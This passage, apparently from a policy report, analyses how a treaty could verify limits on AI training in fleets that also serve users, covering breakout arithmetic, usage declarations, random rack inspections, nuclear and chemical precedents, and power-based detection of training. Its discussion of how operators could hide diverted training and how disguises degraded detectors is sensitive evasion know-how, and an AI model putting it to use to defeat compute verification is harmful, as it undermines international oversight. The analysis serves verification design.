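This is one company's account of one day, and it covers about 2,200 GPUs at the peak, far fewer than a frontier run would use. DeepSeek doesn't say what the machines did at night. They may have run many small experiments, which are easier to start than one large job. Google serves users in every time zone, so its demand may dip less. But Google has commercial reasons to make switching chips between serving and training easy. Wongpanich and colleagues explain in their preprint that the designers of an AI fleet have to trade specialisation for fungibility, the ability to use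 the same chips for different work.

### What keeps chips in service

An operator needs enough serving chips for the busiest hour of the day. Outside that hour some of them are idle, and the operator can use those for training without outsiders noticing. Moving more chips than that to training would mean slower answers, refused requests or fewer features, which users would see.

Taking chips away from serving also costs money. At the prices of DeepSeek's more expensive model, its service would have earned $562,027 that day, or about $13 per GPU-hour, against an assumed rental cost of $2. DeepSeek says its actual revenue was much lower, since some of its services are free and others cheaper. A frontier run of 69 million chip-hours, the size used below, would give up about $140 million at the rental price or about $900 million at the full selling price. Newer chips do more work per hour, so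 the loss could be several times greater. Even so, it would be small beside the $175 billion or more that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to invest in 2026. The loss might deter a company that cared only about profit, but probably not a government that had decided to break the treaty.

Contracts tie up another part of the fleet. Google's AI researchers, including some at DeepMind, now compete for TPUs that the company has also promised to Anthropic and Meta, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, which relays a 2026 Bloomberg report. Anthropic's deal alone covers five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years. Google did not dispute the report and said the whole industry is short of chips.

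This suggests that a large unused reserve is unlikely, so a big diversion would have to take chips from someone. If Google took them from Anthropic, an outside company would know within hours and have good reason to complain. No outside company would notice in the same way if Google took chips from its own search and advertising. The shortage also partly reflects internal priorities. The Next Web cites Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who describes managers rationing the chips by seniority. Google's leadership could change those priorities in a day.

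The arrangement of the chips is a harder limit. Wongpanich and colleagues warn that a training job may never start if it needs thousands of chips in a particular layout and the free ones are in different clusters or data centres. Serving doesn't require the chips to be together, because each copy of a model can answer users separately. Optical switches solve this problem within a pod, but a frontier run needs several pods. StorageReview reports that the network joining Google's 8t pods carries about 350 gigabits per second for each chip, compared with 19,200 for a chip's links inside its pod. Pods of 8i serving chips are much smaller, so a run on 32,000 of those chips would span more than 30 pods.

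### A fleet of a million chips

Suppose an operator owns one million accelerators in about 13,900 racks of 72. The racks are modeled on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the system in Lucid Computing's calculation. Using Google's 64-chip racks instead would make little difference to the arithmetic.

Lucid Computing takes as its reference a frontier run that processes 40 trillion tokens at 24 trillion operations each, which comes to about 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumes that each chip can reach 10 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and that training achieves 40% of this. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model. An AI research tool generated the appendix with these numbers, by the company's own account, but they are easy to check:

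chip-hours = FLOP in the run / (peak speed × fraction achieved × 3,600 seconds)

= 10²⁷ / (10¹⁶ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million

Dividing by the number of chips gives the length of the run:

- 32,000 chips (about 440 racks, 3% of the fleet) take 90 days.
- 100,000 chips (about 1,400 racks, 10%) take 29 days.
- 500,000 chips (about 6,900 racks, half the fleet) take 6 days.

Taking a day to reassign the chips would lengthen the 29-day run by about 3% and the six-day run by about a sixth. So for most violations, computation takes up nearly all of the breakout time, and a verifier gains little by slowing reassignment.

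The chips not needed for serving when demand is low might supply enough capacity on their own. If 600,000 of the chips serve users at the peak and demand follows DeepSeek's daily curve, an average of 110,000 are not needed for serving. They provide about 2.7 million chip-hours a day, so the reference run would take 26 days. This estimate ignores the time lost to stopping and restarting the run every day, and it assumes the operator doesn't already use those chip-hours for something else.

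The result depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. The 10 petaFLOPS looks like a figure for sparse arithmetic, in which Nvidia's chips skip some of the zeros in a calculation. StorageReview explains that this doubles the theoretical speed. Ordinary training is dense, with few zeros to skip, so it would run at about half the speed. Google's Ironwood chips reach 4.6 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, which is also about half. At that speed, every time in the list would double. The slower figure may be more realistic, but a verifier who plans for the faster one is less likely to underestimate how quickly a company could train a model.

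A shorter run that only improves an existing model changes the result far more. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit for post-training at a tenth of its limit for training a new model. If the same ratio holds at the frontier, an improvement run would take 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Run | Chip-hours | 32,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference run, 10²⁷ FLOP | 69 million | 90 days | 29 days | 6 days |
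| Same run, chips half as fast | 139 million | 6 months | 58 days | 12 days |
| Run of 10²⁸ FLOP | 694 million | 2.5 years | 9.5 months | 58 days |
| Improvement run, 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.9 million | 9 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| Improvement run, chips half as fast | 14 million | 18 days | 6 days | 28 hours |

Improvement runs also suit a serving fleet better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks by running inference, which serving chips already do, so the operator would have to regroup only the chips that update the weights.

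The columns for large numbers of chips are optimistic for a violator, because machine failures would slow the runs. Zu and colleagues found that 0.08% of TPU v4 machines, which hold four chips each, fail on an average day. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would lose 20 machines a day, and a run on 500,000 would lose 100. If every failure stopped the run for five minutes, the larger run would be stopped for more than eight hours a day and take about nine days instead of six. The smaller run would lose about 7% of its time. To reduce these losses, Zu and colleagues planned to keep spare racks ready and move a run's state to them without saving a checkpoint first. Google's target for 8t pods is to lose no more than 3% of their time.

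The network sets another limit. The one Google announced with the 8t joins about 134,000 chips in a single data centre, so a run on 100,000 chips would fit inside it, but one on 500,000 would need several such networks. Google says performance could grow almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to a million in one training cluster, but according to StorageReview, no deployment has come near that. The six-day run is therefore close to the fastest this fleet could manage, and an operator's first attempt would probably take longer.

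A violator would need few chips to reach the low ceiling in MIRI's draft. A single rack could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 40 days, and ten racks could finish it in four. The verifier might have to notice the diversion of just one rack in 13,900, so negotiators who chose that ceiling could not rely on a large diversion of chips to reveal a violation.

### Detection, response and breakout

A use-based limit can prevent a forbidden model only if

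detection time + response time < breakout time

Detection time runs from the start of the violation until the verifier knows of it, and response time runs from then until the training stops. The chips are in the operator's buildings and the verifier can't switch them off, so during the response time governments would have to decide whether they believed the evidence, confront the operator's government, and apply enough pressure to get the run shut down.

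Rearranging the rule gives the number of chips that an operator would need to finish before anyone could stop it:

chips needed = chip-hours in the run / (24 × days for detection and response)

The times in the table are illustrative because no treaty of this kind exists. With monthly reports, a violation could go undetected for 30 days, even if the verifier recognised it as soon as the report arrived.

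| Verification and response | Total | Chips needed, 10²⁷ FLOP | Chips needed, 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports, two weeks to respond | 44 days | 66,000 (7% of the fleet) | 6,600 (0.7%) |
| Weekly checks, one week to respond | 14 days | 207,000 (21%) | 21,000 (2%) |
| Daily checks, three days to respond | 4 days | 723,000 (72%) | 72,000 (7%) |

Monthly reports would not be enough for the reference run, because the operator could finish it between reports by diverting 7% of its chips, and it might find that capacity when traffic is low. With weekly checks, it would need a fifth of its chips, located close together and running almost without interruption, and its users and customers would probably notice the lost capacity. Daily checks would rule out the reference run in practice, if they worked.

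Improvement runs are much harder to stop. Under weekly checks, the operator would need 21,000 chips, or about 290 racks, which is less than the normal variation in many fleets. Even with daily checks and a response within three days, 7% of the fleet would be enough for such a run. Inspectors would have to sample enough racks to find a violation of that size. A frontier developer could also repeat these runs, improving its model a little each time.

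The rule doesn't account for punishment after a violation. A government that expected severe sanctions might obey the treaty even if it could finish a training run before anyone noticed, but sanctions may not outweigh a decisive military or economic lead. Punishment also comes too late to remove the model, because the operator can copy the finished weights to other sites in minutes and serve the model with far fewer chips than it took to train. Late detection is therefore less useful here than for a violation that governments can reverse, such as an undeclared building that they can demolish.

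A capacity limit gives more warning than a use-based limit. To train a forbidden model, the operator would first have to buy or make extra chips and install them in a data centre with enough electricity, which takes months or years. Under a use-based limit the chips are already installed and running, so that part of the breakout time disappears. To compensate, the verifier has to detect violations faster, or the negotiators have to make the training run itself take longer, for example by slowing the links between racks. The negotiators could also help governments respond faster by agreeing in advance what each finding would trigger.

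## What would a declaration of use contain, and could inspectors check it?

Frequent checks are of little use to a verifier that doesn't know what the fleet is supposed to be doing, so arms-control treaties often begin with declarations. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, gave each other lists of their largest warships. A capacity limit would need only a similar list of chips. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier could ask what a party owns, search for clusters missing from the list, and ignore what the chips do. A use-based limit also needs a usage declaration, in which the operator states which chips did which kind of work and for how long.

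The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, checks whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues build on this distinction for AI. An operator could make an incorrect declaration by labelling frontier training as recommendation training, or an incomplete one by leaving out a run and recording its chips as idle. It could also train on undeclared chips, which a usage declaration would not cover. *How to Catch a GPU* cites research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million could include chips at hidden sites.

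### Drafting the declaration

None of the proposals discussed so far drafts a usage declaration for a mixed fleet, but between them they contain most of its parts. *How to Catch a GPU* finds reports on the use of computing power in five of the eight treaty proposals it compares. Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a register of chips that gives their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, with an update at least every 90 days. Article IV adds an advance report on each large training run, including an estimate of its FLOP. For a mixed fleet, the declaration would also have to cover ordinary work:

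| Part | What the operator would state |
|---|---|
| Racks | Site, chip type, serial numbers, connections to other racks, whether the rack works |
| Class of work | Which class each rack worked on, with the time of every change |
| Chip-hours | Daily total for each class at each site |
| Large runs | Start, end, racks used, FLOP, and the model that the run started from |
| Notice | Planned moves of racks into training, above an agreed size |

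One day's totals for the imaginary fleet of a million chips might look like this. The split is invented, except for the daily demand curve, which again follows DeepSeek's.

| Declared class | Chip-hours in one day |
|---|---|
| Serving users (600,000 chips at the peak) | 11.7 million |
| Bulk inference on the same chips when demand is low | 2.7 million |
| Training recommendation models (200,000 chips) | 4.8 million |
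| Research experiments (150,000 chips) | 3.6 million |
| Idle or in repair (50,000 chips) | 1.2 million |
| Total | 24 million |

The reference run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 3% of the fleet would use about 770,000 chip-hours a day. An operator could hide that under any of the five headings. Even the idle chips would be enough to hide it, which is presumably why the draft treaty counts broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction.

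The declaration has to name the model that each run started from, because an operator could otherwise report one long run as many short ones, each beginning where the last one stopped. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests starting every run from random weights that inspectors can reproduce from a short number. That would work for pre-training a language model, but an advertising model's daily update continues from yesterday's weights, so the verifier would need a record of the whole chain of updates.

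The FLOP figure also needs a definition. During training, chips often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, because fetching them from memory would take longer. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish the operations a model requires from those the hardware carries out. Two honest operators could report different totals for the same run unless the treaty specified which operations to count.

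Advance notice is the hardest part of the declaration to draft. Scher and colleagues ask for 14 days' notice before chips move from one place to another. Requiring the same notice whenever a rack switched to different work would be unmanageable, since Google's scheduler starts and stops jobs all day and DeepSeek switches machines to training every night. Exempting small changes wouldn't solve the problem, because the ordinary dip in demand frees an average of 110,000 chips, more than three times as many as the reference run needs. A running total of the chip-hours moved into training would probably work better. The operator would have to explain itself whenever that total reached, say, a tenth of the chip-hours in a forbidden run. An operator that used all its off-peak chips for some kind of training would reach that point in less than three days.

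### What the operator's accounts already contain

Google could fill in much of the declaration from its existing records. Its scheduler has to track which racks each job occupies, and its papers break down chip use by model type, stage of work and energy. Baker and colleagues note that the chip-hour is also the industry's standard billing unit. An engineer can calculate a run's FLOP from the model's design, or measure it with profiling software or counters built into the chip.

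The company's records probably don't include the treaty's classes. A company that wants to control its costs records which team used the chips and for which product, but it has little reason to record whether a batch of generated text later helped to train a frontier model. Google's fleet paper groups advertising models and frontier models under one category, training. An employee of the operator would have to add the treaty's label to each job.

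### Do the totals add up?

The verifier's basic test is a subtraction:

unexplained chip-hours = (number of chips × hours) − chip-hours that declared work accounts for

To find the last figure, Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the declared FLOP by the speed the chips could reach if run efficiently. Suppose an honest operator declares a permitted run of 10²⁷ FLOP on chips with a peak of 10 petaFLOPS. The run reached only 30% of peak speed, so it took 93 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 43%, the top of Meta's range for Llama 3, it will accept only 65 million chip-hours, and the other 28 million will look unexplained. If it assumes 30%, an operator that secretly reaches 43% has those 28 million chip-hours to spare, enough for four improvement runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume high efficiency and then help the operator achieve it, perhaps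 with compensation. Serving is much harder to account for than training, because it can run at anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of peak speed, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

Outside figures could help inspectors check a declaration, but most are too coarse to reveal a diversion of 3% of the fleet. The obvious one is electricity use, which a utility can report or a meter can measure. If a chip draws a quarter more power in training than in serving, moving 3% of the fleet from serving to training would raise the fleet's consumption by less than 1%. For comparison, Baker and colleagues report that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. If the diverted chips had been idle, consumption could rise by up to about 3%, but a hot week or a popular new product could have the same effect.

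A verifier can roughly estimate how many chips serving needed from the number of requests served, if it knows how much computation an average request takes. In the invented day above, a 7% error in that figure would be enough to hide the reference run. The figure also depends on the model. Baker and colleagues warn that people with small amounts of data might not notice if a somewhat smaller model than the declared one had processed it. Using the smaller model would free chips for other work.

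Published token counts have the same weakness and others. Google said in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, about fifty times as many as a year earlier. Growth that fast would hide a 3% diversion. A small model also uses far less computation per token than a large one. Unless the company says otherwise, the total might also include text it generated for its own training, in which case a secret reinforcement-learning project would raise the count and look like growth in customer use.

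Revenue figures are more trustworthy because outside auditors check them, but listed companies publish them only every three months, which is about as long as the reference run would take on 3% of the fleet. Some services earn no revenue directly, and diverting idle chips would not reduce revenue.

Interviews with staff are different, because their chance of catching a violation depends on how many people know about it and hardly at all on how many chips it uses. A secret run on 3% of the fleet would need much the same team as one on 30%. According to Baker and colleagues, the people who would know of undeclared work in a declared data centre include the researchers and engineers who do it, colleagues whose jobs change to hide it, managers who order it, and the staff who run the cluster. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people. Under the proposed programme, relevant employees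 would regularly visit a building that the verifier controls, all for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Each employee could privately compare the declaration with what they knew of their own work.

Interview and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and financial regulators already pay whistleblowers large rewards. But Baker and colleagues are unsure whether these programmes would work against a government that chose loyal staff and told each of them very little. Keeping staff uninformed is easier in a mixed fleet, because an engineer who keeps serving chips running may not know what the text they produce is for. Interviews could reveal a 3% diversion, but a verifier could not rely on them to do so, and checks on electricity, requests, tokens and revenue would almost certainly miss it.

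*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from methods that need its permission or special hardware. For a diversion of this size, the verifier would need access.

### Inspecting racks at random

Inspectors don't have to visit every rack. Suppose a fleet has N racks, of which the operator has diverted d, and inspectors choose n at random. Each diverted rack escapes the sample with a probability of about 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. If the verifier can accept a chance b of missing the diversion, then

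n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

Nuclear inspectors use this formula to decide how many containers to check. In the imaginary fleet of 13,900 racks, if 440 were diverted, inspectors would need to check about 94 racks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If 1,389 were diverted, they would need to check about 30. These estimates are slightly high, and an exact calculation gives 93 and 29.

| Diverted racks | What they could train | Inspections for 95% | Inspections for 99% |
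|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁴ FLOP in 40 days | 13,205 | 13,761 |
| 10 | 10²⁴ FLOP in 4 days | 3,598 | 5,130 |
| 290 | 10²⁶ FLOP in 2 weeks | 143 | 219 |
| 440 | 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days | 94 | 145 |
| 1,389 | 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days | 30 | 46 |
| 6,944 | 10²⁷ FLOP in 6 days | 6 | 9 |

A faster run is easier to find because it uses more racks, but it gives inspectors less time. These effects nearly cancel out. The reference run takes about 40,000 rack-days however the operator spreads it, so the required pace is

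inspections per day = N × ln(1/b) / rack-days in the run = 13,900 × 3.0 / 40,000 ≈ 1

Inspecting one random rack a day would give a 95% chance of finding the run before it ended, whether it lasted 29 days or 90. Shavit similarly found, for individual chips, that stretching a run over a longer period improves the violator's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%.

Governments need time to respond before the run ends, so the verifier has to subtract that time from the days available for inspection. If they need a week, the pace rises to 1.1 racks a day for the 90-day run and 1.4 for the 29-day run. No pace is enough for the six-day run, because it ends before governments can respond. An improvement run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 32,000 chips takes nine days, so inspectors would have two days to find it and would have to visit about 46 racks a day.

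At the low ceiling in the draft treaty, sampling stops being practical. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses only about 40 rack-days, so inspectors would have to visit more than 1,000 racks every day. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that a lower threshold doesn't in itself weaken control over declared sites, because the regime it describes monitors every chip. That argument holds for permanent instruments on every rack, but not for visiting teams that check a sample.

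All of these numbers hold only if an inspector who reaches a diverted rack recognises the diversion. If inspectors recognise it only half the time, they need twice as many visits. An inspector can check whether a container of uranium holds the declared amount, but cannot tell by looking at a rack of chips which model it is working on.

### How much notice would inspectors give?

An operator that knows inspectors are coming could switch its racks from training back to serving users until they leave. The draft treaty only suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any chip cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, which would give the operator time to save a checkpoint and restore serving. If inspectors came every week and each visit interrupted training for a full day, a violator's 90-day run would take about 105 days.

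Resident inspectors would cut the warning to a few minutes, especially if they picked a rack on the spot and operators had to leave it running. The draft treaty puts inspectors at sites that do large permitted training runs, and the regime in *How to Catch a GPU* begins with permanent physical access to the chips and adds tamper-proof cameras. A large operator would need such teams at every site with enough connected chips to matter. The visits would also have to be frequent, and Baker and colleagues estimate that making checks several times faster raises their cost by roughly the same factor.

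The verifier could save some of that cost by inspecting more heavily where the accounts don't add up. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification of an ambiguous finding, then running a focused investigation with a higher sampling rate, and demanding that chips be switched off only in an extreme case. The early steps take time, which an operator could use to finish an improvement run.

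### Uranium, chemicals and bombers

Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent for an account of chip-hours. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and their plants keep a running balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors check declared stocks with their own measurements. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. It aims to detect the diversion of that much within one month if the plutonium is ready to use, or three months if it is still in spent fuel. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, the goal is a year. These deadlines reflect how long a country would need to turn the material into a weapon. Negotiators could set similar goals for chip-hours, based on how many a forbidden training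 run would need and how quickly a company could complete one.

Large nuclear plants also have the problem that a small percentage error in a large total can hide a violation. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. But missing plutonium is still missing at the next stocktaking, and the IAEA can remeasure the whole stock if a result is doubtful, whereas a verifier can't recount last month's chip-hours.

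Enrichment plants resemble mixed fleets more closely because, as Shavit notes, the same kind of centrifuge can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. At some of these plants, the IAEA can enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking. This works because rearranging the pipes takes longer than that, and because inspectors can tell much later from uranium particles on the surfaces what the machines produced. A pod can change its work in minutes and leaves no such particles.

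The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers private companies that make useful products from chemicals that could also go into weapons. Companies declare their plants and what these produce above set amounts, governments pass the declarations on, and inspectors visit a selection of the plants. Firms may cover sensitive equipment during a visit, which search and advertising companies would probably want to do too. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice to plants that handle the more dangerous of these industrial chemicals, and 120 hours' notice to plants that handle the less dangerous ones. A chemical plant has trouble removing every trace of an illegal product in that time, but an operator of AI chips could return its whole fleet to serving search and ads in less than half of the 48 hours.

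The convention also allows a challenge inspection, in which one member demands a visit to a suspicious site in another. Up to 108 hours can pass between the team's arrival in the country and its entry to the site. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so its value as a deterrent is hard to judge. Scher and colleagues modelled theirs on the convention's, and six of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include something similar. Demanding such an inspection over a 3% diversion would require evidence that the accounting checks could not provide.

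Strategic-arms treaties had to deal with bombers that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. New START, the American–Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, counted each deployed bomber equipped for nuclear weapons as one warhead, whatever it carried. To take a bomber out of the count, a country had to convert it so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The United States converted 41 of its B-52H bombers, and Russia complained in 2018 that it could not confirm that the conversion worked.

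New START limited what bombers could do rather than checking how they were used, and even then the parties disagreed about whether a physical change was good enough. The equivalent for AI would be to count every chip that can train as a training chip, which amounts to a capacity limit, or to alter serving chips so that they can't train. Either would deprive the operator of a flexible fleet. Bombers were also easier to inspect, because there were far fewer of them than there are AI chips and an inspector could look for a missing part. The 1991 START I treaty separated roles by location, banning intercontinental missiles from space launch sites. An AI treaty could require separate buildings for training and serving, but companies run mixed fleets largely because sharing the chips is cheaper.

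### Weight snapshots

Chips don't leave lasting traces of their use by themselves, as uranium does, so Shavit's 2023 proposal, the first detailed scheme for checking training runs, would make them record some. While a chip was training a model, its built-in software would take a hash of the piece of the weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. The chip would keep the hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. The operator would store a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and the saved checkpoints. An inspector who took a hash from a chip could ask for the transcript that led to those weights and rerun a few segments of the training to check that the transcript was genuine.

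The scheme would largely solve the problem of notice, because switching a chip back to serving doesn't erase its log. It would also need few visits. By Shavit's formula, checking about 24 chips a month in the imaginary fleet would give a 90% chance of catching the reference run. But the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the forbidden size, because a snapshot from the first half looks like one from a legal run that stopped there. Shavit estimated that about 230 inspectors could watch ten million chips around the world for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

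The snapshots could be especially helpful for a mixed fleet. Shavit mentions in a footnote that chips doing inference could log their weights too. Chips serving a declared assistant would then log the same registered weights for weeks, while chips in a training run would log weights that kept changing.

Shavit acknowledged that nobody had a proven way to reject a false transcript, and that researchers had already broken an earlier method. Chips also do scientific computing, which has no weights to log, and no reliable method existed for telling such work from training. Shavit therefore let operators exempt some of their chips, so the guarantee covered only the rest. This is a serious weakness for a treaty on use, because 3% of the fleet is enough to violate it. One defence against false transcripts is to make the operator commit to its training data before the run starts, but this is difficult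 in reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data during the run.

Later work kept the transcripts and reruns but changed much of the rest. In Shavit's scheme, chips would record their own activity and inspectors would look for physical tampering. Baker and colleagues think the security features in current chips would probably not withstand a determined state, so they add separate recording devices outside the chips. Scher and Thiergart want the operator's register to cover serving too, so that operators can no longer hide work on exempt chips. They also warn that better methods for training across many small sites weaken any exemption based on size. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that such training will lose almost no efficiency, so they include small data centres in the regime as well. They judge that states could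 not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need new monitoring hardware in the data centres and a shared facility, inspected by both sides, to analyse the records.

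## Can power and chip measurements tell training from serving?

Random inspections work only if inspectors can recognise a diverted rack. Its electricity use may reveal the diversion, because a chip's pattern of power use depends on the work it is doing. In 2026 researchers tested three ways of measuring this pattern: counters built into the chip, a probe around its power cables, and a meter on the supply of a whole building. All three did well when the operator was not hiding anything. A mixed fleet is harder to check, because much of the training in it would be legal.

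### Why training leaves a trace

In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle together. They work at high power through the forward and backward passes, then their power falls while they wait for gradients to cross the network. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of rack power supply, an Nvidia H100's power drops by about 80% almost instantly when communication starts. Since all the chips pause at once, the whole building's power consumption falls too. Gan and Ranganathan (2025) report in *Balance of power* that large training jobs at Google caused swings of tens of megawatts, which could recur every few seconds for weeks or months.

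Serving has a rhythm too, but each machine keeps its own. A chip first reads the user's prompt, which is quick and takes a lot of power. It then writes the answer token by token, which takes longer and uses less power because the speed of the memory holds it back. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of GPU power recordings, shows continuous serving as repeated swings between these two levels. Users send their requests at different times, however, so the swings of different machines partly cancel out. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, point out how much this matters at scale. If each of N machines swings by an amount a, then

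training: total swing ≈ N × a

serving: total swing ≈ √N × a

With 10,000 machines, the training swing is about 100 times larger.

Training also shows in the power measurements of a single chip. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, estimate that training on a piece of text takes three times the energy of just running the model on it. An operator can't avoid the extra energy without giving up the learning. After the backward pass the chip updates the weights, which serving never does. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found this update the most recognisable part of training. They expect memory speed to limit the update, and the chip's power dips while it lasts.

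The level of power is a weaker clue. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the rated power unused at its peak, while inference left about 21%. A busy serving cluster and a badly run training cluster could easily use the same share of their rated power.

### How well the measurements work when nobody is hiding

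The 2026 studies differ in where they measure and in how much real hardware they used:

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Nine counters inside the chip | Current in the chip's power cables | Power of a whole building |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia GPU models, up to 8 chips at once | One Nvidia H200 | None (simulation) |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 20 |
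| One observation | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Data | 1,404 runs | 930 recordings, plus 680 of disguised training | 200 simulated recordings with a large training run and 200 without, for each setting |

The counters can be read with no overhead. They report how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the host computer. Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari recorded them during 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to label each half-minute of data. It labelled 98.2% of the half-minutes correctly, recognising 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of everything else as training. Five-second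 observations worked almost as well. But the inference runs didn't include serving many users at once, which Rahman and Tajdari list as a gap in their data. That kind of serving takes up most of the chips in a fleet like Google's.

An operator could falsify the counters, so Gargiulo and Kulp measured from outside the chip. They recorded 17 language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A similar detector distinguished inference, training and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies. Accuracy was still about 95% after they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so a cheaper probe might be good enough. However, the inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts, not the generation of answers. Generation is the longer phase of serving,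 so the 97% may not carry over to a chat assistant.

Putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of equipment, and Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one meter per building could be enough. They had no recordings from a real facility. For training, they used a published model of how AI affects the power grid, in which the training cycle repeats about once a second and power drops by about 30% during synchronisation. They wrote the serving model themselves and have not compared it with measurements.

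The speed of a real training cycle drifts when chips overheat or links slow down. A test that looked for a peak at one frequency found 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs with moderate drift. A method adapted from sonar and gravitational-wave research instead follows the signal as its frequency changes. With the alarm set to go off in 1% of five-minute windows at a building without a large training run, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from a single window. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, detection fell to about a third.

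### What it costs to hide

All three teams also acted as an operator trying to disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari did this for five rounds, disguising training in new ways and then retraining the detector on the results. The final detector caught 92% on average when tested on kinds of disguise it had not seen. The hardest cases came from an attacker who had studied the previous version of the detector, which caught as few as 6% of these runs. After retraining, the detector caught all the disguises it had trained on, but only 43% to 87% of similar ones that were new to it. It caught at least 99.6% when training ran on several chips at once, but those tests did not include this attacker. Rahman and Tajdari did not measure what the disguises cost, so their argument that the extra energy would make hiding uneconomic at frontier scale is plausible but untested.

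Gargiulo and Kulp did measure the cost. They tried four disguises and caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having trained on them. They caught the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule that looks for the weight update. They designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so its success is a poor guide to how the detector would do against the next one. Across the four, the operator lost between 28% and 69% of its training speed. A run that loses a share s of its speed takes

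time = normal time / (1 − s)

so the reference run on 100,000 chips would take 40 to 94 days instead of 29. The measured runs were fine-tuning of fairly small models on one chip, and the loss could be different for a run on thousands.

In the simulation, Kimpson and colleagues tested eight disguises at 46 settings, and the detector still caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of them. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute windows. But a frontier run lasts for weeks, so the verifier can add up weak evidence. For each window, the researchers calculated p, roughly the share of 5,000 reference windows without a large training run that looked at least as suspicious. They then multiplied together the values of

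e = 1 / (2√p)

and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000, which keeps the chance of ever accusing an innocent building below about 0.1%. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 has an e of 0.7 and pulls the product down. A window more suspicious than all 5,000 reference windows has an e of 35, so two in a row are enough for an alarm.

This test caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would probably not catch the rest, because for nearly all of them the product did not tend to grow. The disguise didn't slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, or 81% more after tuning the training settings. Nobody knows whether the increase is as large for frontier models.

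Even an imperfect detector therefore helps the verifier's other checks. With a 93% penalty, the reference run would take 134 million chip-hours instead of 69 million, giving random inspections about twice as many chances to find it. To finish within the 14 days allowed by weekly checks and a week's response, an operator would need 400,000 chips instead of 207,000. An improvement run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still need only 40,000 chips, or 4% of the fleet.

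### False alarms in a fleet of a million chips

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a meter with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises about three false alarms a day. The total depends on how many meters the fleet needs. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GPUs. It has five buildings and, by their description, 60 main switchboards, and each switchboard feeds many smaller panels that can deliver up to 197.5 kilowatts. If the imaginary fleet used the same layout, the numbers would be roughly these:

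| Position of the meters | Chips per meter | Meters in the fleet | False alarms a day, 1% per window | False alarms, day-long test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 16,600 | 60 | 170 | One every 17 days |
| Main switchboard | 1,400 | 720 | 2,100 | Five a week |
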